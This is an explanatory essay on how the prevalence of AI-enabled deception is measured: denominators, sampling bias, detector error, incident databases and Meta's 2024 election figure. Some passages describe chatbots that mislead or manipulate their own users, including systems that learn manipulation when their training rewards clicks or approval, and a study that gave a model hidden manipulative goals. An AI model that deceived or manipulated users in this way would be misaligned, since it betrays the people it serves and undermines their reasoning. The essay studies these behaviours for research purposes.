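# How often AI is used to deceive people, and how that can be measured

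## What counts as AI-enabled manipulation, and what prevalence means

AI-enabled manipulation is the deception or covert influence of people through AI-generated content or an AI system, whether a person directs it or the system does it unprompted. It includes faked photographs of news events, cloned voices in phone scams, fraudulent emails drafted by a chatbot, and conversations in which a chatbot misleads its own user. Most of it relies on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request.

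Nobody knows precisely how common AI-enabled manipulation is. Published figures range from a fraction of one percent to a quarter or more of the material examined. Much of this variation arises because studies count different things and divide by different totals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes a lack of comprehensive and reliable statistics on the frequency and severity of harm from fake content. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, which collect reported cases.

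### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Researchers usually define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion, in which one person gives another honest reasons and leaves them free to weigh them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, as when a scammer invents a deadline. Manipulation doesn't require false statements, so a companion app that exploits a user's loneliness to prolong a conversation may be manipulative even if everything it says is true.

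Many definitions also require covertness, the degree to which the target is unaware of the attempt to change their mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but not a requirement, because some philosophers have offered counterexamples.

Definitions also differ on whether deception has to succeed, which matters a good deal for counting. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines deception by its aim, as a strategy for inducing a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, "deceive" is a success verb, so deception occurs only when someone comes to hold the false belief. A fraudulent email that goes straight to a spam folder is deception under the first definition but only an attempt under the second.

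Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation separately from their results. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they had people discuss public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use them. A control group read information cards. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a count of attempts is a poor measure of how many people were misled.

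### Three nested groups

The widest group is all AI-generated content. Most of it, such as illustrations, advertisements, translated menus and jokes, has no deceptive purpose. Some of it is meant to make its audience believe something false, and some of that deceptive content reaches or harms someone. This last group includes different stages, since a person may see a fake without believing it, or believe it without losing anything.

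One image from May 2023 belongs to all three. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated as a genuine photograph, causing confusion and a brief dip in the US stock market. Other cases are harder to classify.

Satire can mislead people unintentionally. In March 2023 Pablo Xavier posted AI-generated pictures of Pope Francis in a Balenciaga coat to a Reddit forum. CSIS classes them as humour but reports that many viewers still do not realise they are synthetic. As Xavier posted them, the pictures belong only to the widest group, even though they left people with a false belief. If someone else reposts one as a news photograph, that post is deceptive. To classify a post, a reviewer therefore needs the caption, the account and the setting as well as the image.

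A label on a parody is good evidence that its maker did not mean to deceive, but much weaker evidence that nobody was deceived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%, so participants still missed most of them.

A real photograph with a false caption is deceptive but falls outside all three groups, because no AI made it. This excludes a lot of deception. CSIS observes that people who spread false narratives still get good results from editing authentic media or sharing it out of context, which limits what AI adds. Intelligence officers have long counted such material as deception. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, includes "true but tailored information" in his definition. If a chatbot wrote the caption, the post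 contains AI-generated content, but software that examined only the picture would correctly classify the picture as genuine.

A scam letter polished with AI is clearly meant to deceive, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed. The fraudster may have written every claim and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. A study that counts any AI assistance will include the letter, while one that requires mostly machine-written text may exclude it. Meeting either definition would not show that the fraud would have failed without AI.

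A chatbot that misleads its own user does not fit these nested categories, since there may be no person who meant to deceive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain how a system can learn such behaviour without its designers intending it. It may imitate manipulative passages in its training data, or its training may reward clicks, approval or viewing time, which manipulation can increase. They propose attributing intent to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves an objective, but there is no agreed way to test for that. This conduct still counts as AI-enabled manipulation. A survey of public posts will miss it because it takes place in private conversations.

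### Counts, rates and units

A count is the number of cases that someone found. A rate is that count divided by a total, called the denominator. Prevalence is a type of rate, the share of a defined population (posts, views, emails, people) that has some property over a stated period. The true number of cases is at least as large as the count of confirmed ones, but without a denominator the count cannot show whether cases are common or rare.

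An invented example shows how much prevalence depends on these choices. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts in a week, 600 of which contain AI-generated images. Of those 600, 60 are meant to deceive. The 10,000 posts receive 4 million views in total, of which 2,000 go to the 60 deceptive posts.

| What the researcher measures (invented data) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with AI-generated images | 600 ÷ 10,000 | 6% |
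| Posts with AI-generated images meant to deceive | 60 ÷ 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Views that went to those deceptive posts | 2,000 ÷ 4,000,000 | 0.05% |

All three results are correct, and the largest is 120 times the smallest. A researcher could also divide 60 by 600 and report that 10% of the AI images were deceptive.

The 0.05% figure uses exposure weighting, which counts each post in proportion to its views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day. If C is the number of views of a post, and Y is 1 when the post breaks a given rule and 0 when it does not, then

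prevalence = (sum of C × Y over all posts) ÷ (sum of C over all posts).

Facebook (2019) defended the same measure by comparing it to air quality, which regulators assess by measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. The measure does not count posts that nobody sees.

In the invented example, exposure weighting lowers the figure because the deceptive posts average 33 views, against 400 for posts in general. If the deceptive posts had drawn 200,000 views, the figure would have been 5%. Real AI-generated content can also draw more than its share of attention. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compared each type of misinformation's share of viral posts with its share of all posts in the collection, defining "viral" as the top 1% each month by retweets, favourites and replies. The share of AI-generated images among viral posts was 1.56 times their share of all posts,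 and the ratio for AI-generated video was 1.25. The paper measured reactions rather than views, but its results are reason enough not to assume that AI fakes go unseen.

Deception can also be counted by campaign or by victim, not only by post or view. One campaign may produce thousands of posts, and one victim may receive dozens of messages from the same fraudster. Sparrow (1998), in *Fraud Control in the Health Care Industry*, mentions an older scheme that sent more than $1 billion in false medical bills to scores of American insurers. It would be one case in a count of schemes but scores of cases in a count of victims.

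Two studies summarised in Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content*, a library of research on digital deception, report rates of AI use that differ a hundredfold. Ricker and colleagues took a random 1% of public Twitter posts from one week in March 2023 and estimated that 0.05% of the accounts behind them, or 7,723, used AI-generated profile pictures. Drolsbach and Pröllochs drew about 90,000 misleading posts on the same platform from two years of Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, and found AI-generated content in 5% of them. These rates don't conflict, because the first is a share of accounts in general and the second is a share of posts already judged misleading.

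### Samples, and why size does not cure bias

Researchers can rarely examine everything, so they take a sample. The sampling frame is the collection from which they can draw cases. A frame of public posts excludes every email, telephone call and private message, however large the sample. The inclusion probability is the chance that a given real case ends up in the data. This chance can vary between cases, as long as the researcher knows what it is for each one. Pinterest samples widely viewed and risky-looking items more often, then gives them less weight, so an item with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. An incident database cannot be corrected this way, because newsworthy cases are more likely to be included, by an unknown amount (notability bias).

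Random sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it is drawn from, shrinks as the sample grows. If 6% of a very large collection of posts carry AI images, the share in a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 6%, and the share in a random sample of 100,000 within about 0.15. A larger sample does not reduce selection bias. If people who have encountered a deepfake are twice as likely to answer a survey about deepfakes, inviting ten times as many people brings in ten times as many of both groups, so the survey still overstates the share who have encountered one by the same amount.

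*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares survey estimates with official vaccination records, a rare case in which the true figure was known. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, stayed close to the official figure. The Facebook survey sampled only active Facebook users, and even after weighting, it underrepresented people without college degrees, who were less likely to have been vaccinated.

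They express the error of a sample average as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, and σ the spread of the quantity measured. The term ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer is in the data. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. For a population of 250 million, a sample of 250,000 and a property that half the population has, the square root is about 32 and σ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points. By April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

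### Errors in classification

A detector, which is usually software but can be a person, must also decide which items in a sample are AI-generated. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of genuine items that it does not flag, and the genuine items that it does flag are false positives. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 viewers 18 real and 18 AI-generated video clips. The viewers recognised 64% of the real clips, which is their specificity. Their sensitivity was 79% for clips animated from a still image and 43% for clips generated from a text description.

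Those rates would lead a reviewer to greatly overestimate how common something rare is. With a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 64%, a reviewer of the 10,000 invented posts would flag 258 of the 600 AI images and 3,384 of the 9,400 other posts. The reviewer would therefore report that 36% of the posts are AI-generated, when the true figure is 6%.

Even a far more accurate detector has the same problem when the target is rarer. Dobi and colleagues consider a violation that accounts for 0.1% of views and a labeller that wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. In a million views there are 1,000 true cases and 999 false alarms, so about half of what the labeller flags is wrong. When content is rare, false positives distort the result much more than missed cases do, although a researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. These errors matter in practice because Pinterest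 already labels its samples with a large language model, and Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help it measure prevalence too.

### Deception that nobody notices

People who have been successfully deceived believe that nothing is wrong, so they don't report it. Sparrow, writing about medical billing, called most white-collar frauds "non-self-revealing", meaning that if nobody detects them near the time, they will probably stay invisible forever. The cases an organisation detects are often a tiny fraction of the total and a biased sample of it, since clumsy frauds are easier to catch. If detected cases rise, either fraud or detection may have increased.

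AI probably makes this worse, because people are bad at recognising AI-generated content. Nearly 1,300 North Americans in the CSIS experiment correctly told real from synthetic media 51.2% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to assume that what they saw was authentic. Asking people directly does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that subjects may misunderstand what a system is doing, and that the question itself can prompt them to answer yes. Some people who discover a fraud don't report it because they are embarrassed.

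For these reasons, a measurement should depend as little as possible on anyone having noticed the deception. The OECD reports that Britain, the United States and Ireland check random samples of benefit files for inaccuracies, including files that nobody had questioned. Pinterest's prevalence figures, which also come from sampling, correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports this approach. Random sampling can select skilful deceptions as well as crude ones, but reviewers still have to recognise them, and the fraudsters Sparrow studied took care to submit bills with no visible errors.

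## The AI Incident Database: counting what gets noticed

An incident database holds only cases that somebody noticed, a source published and an editor filed, so it is not a random sample. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive started by the researcher Sean McGregor, is one of the largest for AI. It covers every kind of harm, from robotaxi collisions to fraud. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 supporting reports in it on 10 March 2025. By the end of July 2026, the highest incident number was 1618.

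McGregor took aviation safety as his model. American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents, but the founders of the AI Incident Database could not rely on mandatory reporting. They collected incidents with "sufficient notoriety" for the popular or research press to cover them, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, started with links that two other people had assembled, searched Google for keywords taken from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. The founders told readers to treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents".

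### How a case becomes a record

One AIID record describes two Canadians who received a call from someone using a synthetic copy of their son's voice. The caller also posed as the son's lawyer and asked for legal fees. A case like this can enter the database only if the family realises that the call was a fraud, and they or an investigator conclude that the voice was synthetic. Victims who think a person imitated the voice will report an ordinary scam.

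Next, a source has to publish the story. Richards and colleagues point out that the press favours surprising or controversial events. They add that people submit only a very small fraction of reported cases to the AIID, almost all from English-language media. Most submitters have sent in a single report, but a handful have sent in hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors.

Finally, an editor has to accept the case. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions for editors:

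1. Is there a specific event? A trend or a general risk is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but the source must establish that AI played a part.
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm? Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
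5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A voice-cloning scam can qualify as an incident even if a bank employee stops the transfer and the victim loses nothing. Editors treat such a case as near harm because something outside the AI system prevented the loss. They usually leave out labelled satire. They class a deceptive image made for a laboratory demonstration as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give the example of a news story about deepfakes and internet relationships that did not qualify because it described no specific case.

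The third question would probably exclude a scam letter whose author used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. Even if a letter did depend on AI, its text may not show it. Evidence is often uncertain for images and video too, which is why so many AIID titles contain "purportedly" or "reportedly". Atherton and McGregor caution editors that detection software's output may not be enough evidence to state as fact that something is AI-generated.

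### One record can cover one victim or thousands

Under the guide, editors may file a whole campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They can add a separate record for an event within the campaign if it has its own date, victim or consequences, but they should not create one for every post, image or target. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the boundary is hard to draw because journalists often merge the many harmful events in an influence operation into a single story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

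As a result, records differ enormously in size, though each adds one to the total. Incident 1256 covers deepfake investment advertisements that reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors. Incident 1339 covers one nursery school owner in Indore, India, who reportedly lost 97,500 rupees, a little over $1,000, to a cloned voice. Incident 1486 describes a scam network spread over 15,500 internet domains.

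If a study estimates what share of posts or emails is deceptive but identifies no individual events, the database's editors file it as an issue rather than an incident. This is reasonable in an archive of events, but it means that the incident count leaves out studies that try to measure prevalence.

### Notability bias

The effect of this selection is easy to write down. Divide the true cases into types, and let N be the number of cases of a given type and p their inclusion probability. Then, on average,

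recorded cases = sum over all types of (N × p).

Suppose that in one year there are 100 fake videos of celebrities and 100,000 calls in which a criminal clones a relative's voice.

| Type of case (invented data) | True cases | Inclusion probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity fakes | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Family voice clones | 100,000 | 0.05% | 50 |

The database would contain equal numbers of each, although voice clones are 1,000 times as common. The inclusion probability can be as low as 0.05% even if no single step is unusually strict. If half the families realise that they have been deceived, a fifth of those learn that the voice was synthetic, the press covers 1% of those cases, and editors find and accept half of the covered cases, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

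Now suppose voice cloning becomes a popular subject and the press covers 3% of those cases instead of 1%. The expected number of voice-clone records rises from 50 to 150, and the database doubles from 100 records to 200, even though criminals have made no more calls than before. A researcher who sees only the total cannot tell whether the number of cases (N) or the share that gets recorded (p) has changed.

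The same problem affects comparisons between types of deception. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify AIID records, lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the AI systems in those records. This describes the database accurately but is weak evidence that video is the most common means of deceiving people with AI, because a video of a famous person is much easier to notice and report than a fluent email.

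Editors' attention affects the count as much as the press's does. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. While looking into AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to work backwards through local coverage for cases foreign media had missed. Of the 25 incidents he groups as political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. The comparable group had 16 incidents in the previous three months, so political incidents appear to have risen by more than half. Without the Kosovo cases, they would have fallen to 11. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occurred.

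The number of news reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), suggested that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. But Richards and colleagues found that the number depends heavily on who collected the reports. One prolific submitter said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time.

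In their advice to researchers, Atherton and McGregor say they expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. They describe it as neither a complete record of AI harm nor "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates", and they advise against using its counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure. They add that a lack of records for a country or industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

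### How 108 records became "industrial" fraud

In February 2026, several publications cited the AIID as evidence that deepfake fraud had reached industrial scale. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) attributed the finding to a study by the database. PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, wrote that the AIID had documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents between November 2025 and January 2026.

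The source was a blog post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which reviewed the 108 incidents that editors had added in those three months. The incidents were of all kinds, including a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly killed a cat, a surveillance system that mistook a clarinet for a gun, and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through. Judging by the titles, about 27 of the 108 are scams that reportedly used AI. Only about 16 of those 27 have an incident date within the three months, because editors were also adding older cases, some from 2023.

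Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" and wrote of an "industrial fraud stack" to describe how the frauds work. Scammers produce a fake endorsement cheaply, distribute it through targeted advertising, adjust it according to what draws clicks, and lead victims towards a money transfer. The records support this description well, because the same script recurs with Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister, Malta's prime minister and, repeatedly, Elon Musk. They do not show how many such frauds there are or whether the number is growing.

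The database's growth is poor evidence of whether AI harm is surging. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists Incidents 1153 to 1253, a total of 101, as the additions for August to October 2025. The next three months brought 108, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives 109 for February to April 2026. These steady totals do not show that AI harm was stable, because a small group of editors can process only so many cases. The totals may reflect the editors' working hours more than the amount of harm.

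### The OECD monitor and company lists

The OECD tracks AI incidents with software, which can read far more news than a few editors can. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could, and discard the rest. The models also classify each article, and the event gets the label most common among its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries to check whether it belongs with any of them.

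This produces a much larger count. The OECD website showed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026, and the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 19,533 at the start of December. The count grew by roughly 33 a day, about 20 times the rate at which AIID editors added incidents between May and July.

Much of the difference comes from the rules. The monitor includes warnings about the future, such as a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. It also records industry-wide estimates as single entries, while AIID editors would normally file them as issues. For example, the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) covers a claim by the analysis company Chainalysis that losses worldwide reached $14 billion, and the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) repeats a claim that the volume of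 deepfakes grew by nearly 900%. Some events may also appear more than once, because the software is likely to treat an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) reports incidents and hazards as a share of all AI-related news events, whereas the AIID does not divide its count by a total. The OECD found that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be receiving more media attention. Using a share partly corrects for growing interest in AI, but because the denominator is news, the share would also fall if companies announced more products while deception stayed the same. The data cover media reports, as the paper's title indicates, and the paper tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes.

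Companies that sell protection against deepfakes also publish lists of incidents. Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* held about 2,400 in September 2026, all from public reports. Like the AIID, it depends on publicity, so it is not the "live census" that the company calls it. Public figures and celebrities are the victims in 33% of its incidents, and only 5% involve text. Resemble recorded 64 incidents in the week of 29 June 2026 and 12 in the week of 20 July, but deepfake abuse is unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in three weeks. Resemble also estimates that the incidents reach 643.6 billion people a month. That is about 80 times the world's population, so the figure cannot be a number of different people.

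Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined records from the AIID and Resemble. It reported 150 deepfake incidents in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025, and concluded that their "prevalence" was rising rapidly. Deepfakes may well have become more common, but the totals would also have risen if reporters had covered more cases or the people compiling the lists had searched more thoroughly.

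### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Biologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and in principle it works for incident lists. Let n1 and n2 be the number of cases on each list, and m the number that appear on both. If the lists are independent and every case is equally likely to appear on a given list, the share of the second list that is also on the first (m ÷ n2) should be close to the share of all cases that are on the first (n1 ÷ N). The total is therefore

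N = n1 × n2 ÷ m.

However, some cases are more likely to be listed than others. Suppose there are 200 notable deceptions, each with a probability of 0.8 of appearing on the first list and 0.7 of appearing on the second. Suppose there are also 5,000 obscure ones, each with a probability of 0.01 of appearing on each list.

| Invented data | True cases | Expected on list 1 | Expected on list 2 | Expected on both |
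|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 200 | 160 | 140 | 112 |
| Obscure | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5,200 | 210 | 190 | 112.5 |

The formula gives 210 × 190 ÷ 112.5, or about 355, when the true number is 5,200. The estimate is too low because almost all of the overlap consists of famous cases, and a large overlap makes the lists look nearly complete. The two lists together would already contain about 288 different cases, so the estimate adds very little to them.

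In theory, a researcher could get better estimates by separating the two groups. The estimates would be 160 × 140 ÷ 112 = 200 for the notable cases and 50 × 50 ÷ 0.5 = 5,000 for the obscure ones, both correct. But real lists can only share a whole number of cases. With one shared obscure case, the estimate for that group would be 2,500, and with none the formula would divide by zero. Deciding which cases were obscure would also be difficult, because notability depends on local reporters and editors as well as on the event.

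Real lists also break the assumption of independence. The AIID, the OECD monitor and Resemble's list all rely heavily on news reports, so one article can put the same case on all three, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Deceptions that never become public can't appear on any of them, so the overlap can't be used to estimate their number. Poor matching can make the estimate too high. If AIID editors file a campaign as one incident and the OECD's software divides it into several, a researcher may not recognise the shared cases. With careful matching, capture-recapture could give a rough minimum for the number of newsworthy cases, but not an estimate of all AI-enabled deception.

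### Where researchers have measured under-recording

A more reliable check is to compare a list with records kept for another purpose. *Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police permit records for demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and national television news. Most demonstrations received no coverage. Larger ones were much more likely to be covered, as were those on subjects the media were already following. A count of protests based on the news would therefore have risen whenever editors took up a cause, even if the number of protests had not changed.

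For comparison, researchers have measured under-reporting in medicine, where doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a central authority. The researchers check those reports against hospital records or intensive monitoring of patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

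The range of these results is too wide to give a reliable correction factor. The true number is between five and six times the reported one if 82% of cases go unreported, and 50 times if 98% do. Under-reporting also varied with the drug and the seriousness of the reaction, so a single multiplier would mislead even within medicine. Deepfake scams may be harder still to record, because a victim usually has no trained observer at hand and a journalist must also take an interest in the case. Nobody has a complete file of AI deceptions, comparable to the police permits, against which to check the AIID. For fraud, complaints to the authorities and surveys of victims come closest, but they are also incomplete.

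### What incident databases are good for

An incident database can show that something has happened at least once and, in some detail, how. One AIID record describes an 18-month scam in which fraudsters reportedly posed as Brad Pitt, using manipulated images and fake accounts, and told a French interior decorator that he needed money for kidney treatment. She reportedly left her husband and transferred $850,000. Records from the Balkans show scammers adapting the same script to each country. A video in Albania used the likenesses of a well-known emergency physician and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream, while one in Kosovo used a cardiologist's likeness to sell a treatment for high blood pressure. A random sample of a few hundred posts would probably contain none of these cases.

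Even as a minimum, the count needs care, because the AIID includes allegations that its editors have not independently verified. In one of its most heavily documented incidents, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police recovered no images, although some students and staff reported seeing them. Records like this do not belong in a minimum count of confirmed cases.

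Richards and colleagues used the news reports in the New Jersey record to follow what parents, the school, the police and legislators did after the story became public. Across the database, they found that incidents with no known developer or user of the AI system, most of which involved deepfakes, seemed to provoke the strongest demands for new laws. Researchers can learn about such responses from a biased collection as long as they compare cases within it and do not treat its total as a measure of how common deception is.

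## Meta's 2024 election figure: a platform reports on itself

Social media companies can examine far more of what people post than any outside archive holds, but they also choose which results to publish. In December 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a figure on AI and elections that many news outlets repeated. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that ratings on AI content about elections, politics and social topics "represented less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". The figure covers the European Parliament election and the election periods in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil.

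The ratings come from independent fact-checking organisations that work with Meta. *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (2024), given to a US Senate committee that September, reports nearly 100 of these organisations, working in more than 60 languages.

### The numerator and the denominator

The numerator includes only AI content about elections, politics and social topics, while the denominator includes misinformation on every subject, such as false cures and celebrity hoaxes.

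Suppose fact-checkers rate 10,000 posts as misinformation. Of these, 2,500 concern elections, politics or social topics, and 90 of those contain AI content. Of the 7,500 posts on other subjects, 310 contain AI content.

| What the percentage describes (invented data) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI content on political and social topics, as a share of all fact-checked misinformation | 90 ÷ 10,000 | 0.9% |
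| AI content as a share of political and social misinformation | 90 ÷ 2,500 | 3.6% |
| All AI content as a share of all fact-checked misinformation | 400 ÷ 10,000 | 4% |

Meta reported a share of all fact-checked misinformation, but much of the press reported something close to a share of election misinformation. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) and Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation* (2024) both have the wrong denominator in the headline, though each gives Meta's wording further down. The Washington Times (2024) made the same mistake. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported the denominator correctly. The difference could be large. If a quarter of the fact-checked misinformation was political or social, AI's share of that quarter was up to four times Meta's figure.

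The unit is also unclear. When a fact-checker rates a post, Meta's software copies the rating to identical and nearly identical posts. Clegg did not explain whether a rating copied to 1,000 posts counted once or 1,000 times. He also did not list the ratings that counted as misinformation. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* covers posts rated "False", "Altered", "Partly False" or "Missing Context". Meta usually labels "Missing Context" posts without reducing their distribution.

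### How a post reaches the count

Much of what is public about the selection process comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Its two most detailed descriptions concern videos posted in 2025, so some steps may have worked differently during the 2024 elections.

Fact-checkers rate only public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not private messages, and they are not allowed to rate politicians' own speech. These exclusions leave out both AI fakes and ordinary falsehoods, but nobody knows in what proportions, so their effect on the percentage is unknown.

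Another exclusion applies only to AI content and lowers the figure. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, updated in May 2024, excludes media with a clear AI label from the "Altered" rating, though fact-checkers can still rate a post that makes a separate false claim. Meta's rules also changed during the election year. In *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (2024), Meta said it would start labelling ordinary users' AI content in May and stop removing videos solely under its manipulated-video rule in July. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia voted before either change, so the single percentage combines elections held under different rules.

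Meta's software then looks for likely misinformation, though fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists signals such as user reports and comments that express disbelief. A convincing fake provokes less disbelief than a crude one, so the software probably misses the most successful AI deceptions, which lowers the figure. But crude AI images may attract so many sceptical comments that they raise it, so the net effect is unknown.

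Meta's software flags more posts than fact-checkers can review. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes a fake video of destruction in Haifa, posted in June 2025 by a Facebook page that posed as a news source. Six users reported it, and the software sent it to the fact-checkers' queue the same day. The video received more than 700,000 views. No fact-checker rated it, so a deception like this is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

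Fact-checkers choose freely from the queue, and posts drop out after seven days. Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* explains that Meta can use keywords to gather posts about a major election into a separate view for fact-checkers. This probably raises Meta's figure, because it draws their attention to political posts, including AI fakes, while the denominator covers all subjects. Meta also asks fact-checkers to prioritise viral posts. It is unknown whether they prefer AI fakes because they make good stories or avoid them because they are harder to verify.

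A fact-checker's rating may not show that AI was involved, because Meta has no separate rating for AI. "Altered" covers synthetic video, but also a real speech that someone has slowed down. A false claim would be rated "False" whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Meta must therefore have identified AI content in some other way, which Clegg did not describe. Any AI content it missed was counted in the denominator but not in the numerator, which lowers the figure. Clegg mentions "confirmed or suspected" AI use, so wrong suspicions may have raised the figure a little. For text, the downward effect is probably much stronger, since a fact-checker can disprove a claim without knowing whether AI wrote it.

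The effect of copying ratings is unknown. Agence France-Presse (AFP), one of Meta's partners, had already debunked a very similar Haifa video, but the Board suspects that added text kept Meta's software from matching the two. In the Philippine case, the video was real footage of a Serbian protest with chants dubbed over it, and an added song prevented a match. Small changes can therefore hide both AI fakes and ordinary ones from the software.

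### What Meta did not publish

The statement contains no counts. "Less than 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.01%, and a small percentage does not show that the volume was small. If Meta's total were ten million posts, 0.9% would be 90,000.

PetaPixel noted that Clegg also gave no figures for views. The Oversight Board cites a BBC report that three AI-generated videos of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran drew more than 100 million views. Those videos could add as few as three items to a count of ratings.

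The figure also has no breakdown by country. A country that supplied a tenth of the ratings could have had a rate of 9% while the others had almost none, and the overall rate would still be 0.9%. This matters because fact-checking is uneven. The Oversight Board called it "asymmetric depending on language and market" in an earlier case about an edited video of President Biden.

Finally, Meta gave no estimate of error. A complete count of ratings has no random sampling error, but it can still be wrong if posts are misclassified. Readers would need to know how Meta identified AI content, how often it was wrong, and which dates it included in each election period.

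### How far to accept Meta's reading

Clegg concluded that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way" and that any impact was "modest and limited in scope". This is partly credible, because the ratings came from outside organisations that look for viral falsehoods, and large numbers of recognisable AI fakes would probably have taken up more than 1% of their work. Axios also reported that most viral misinformation was real material in a false context.

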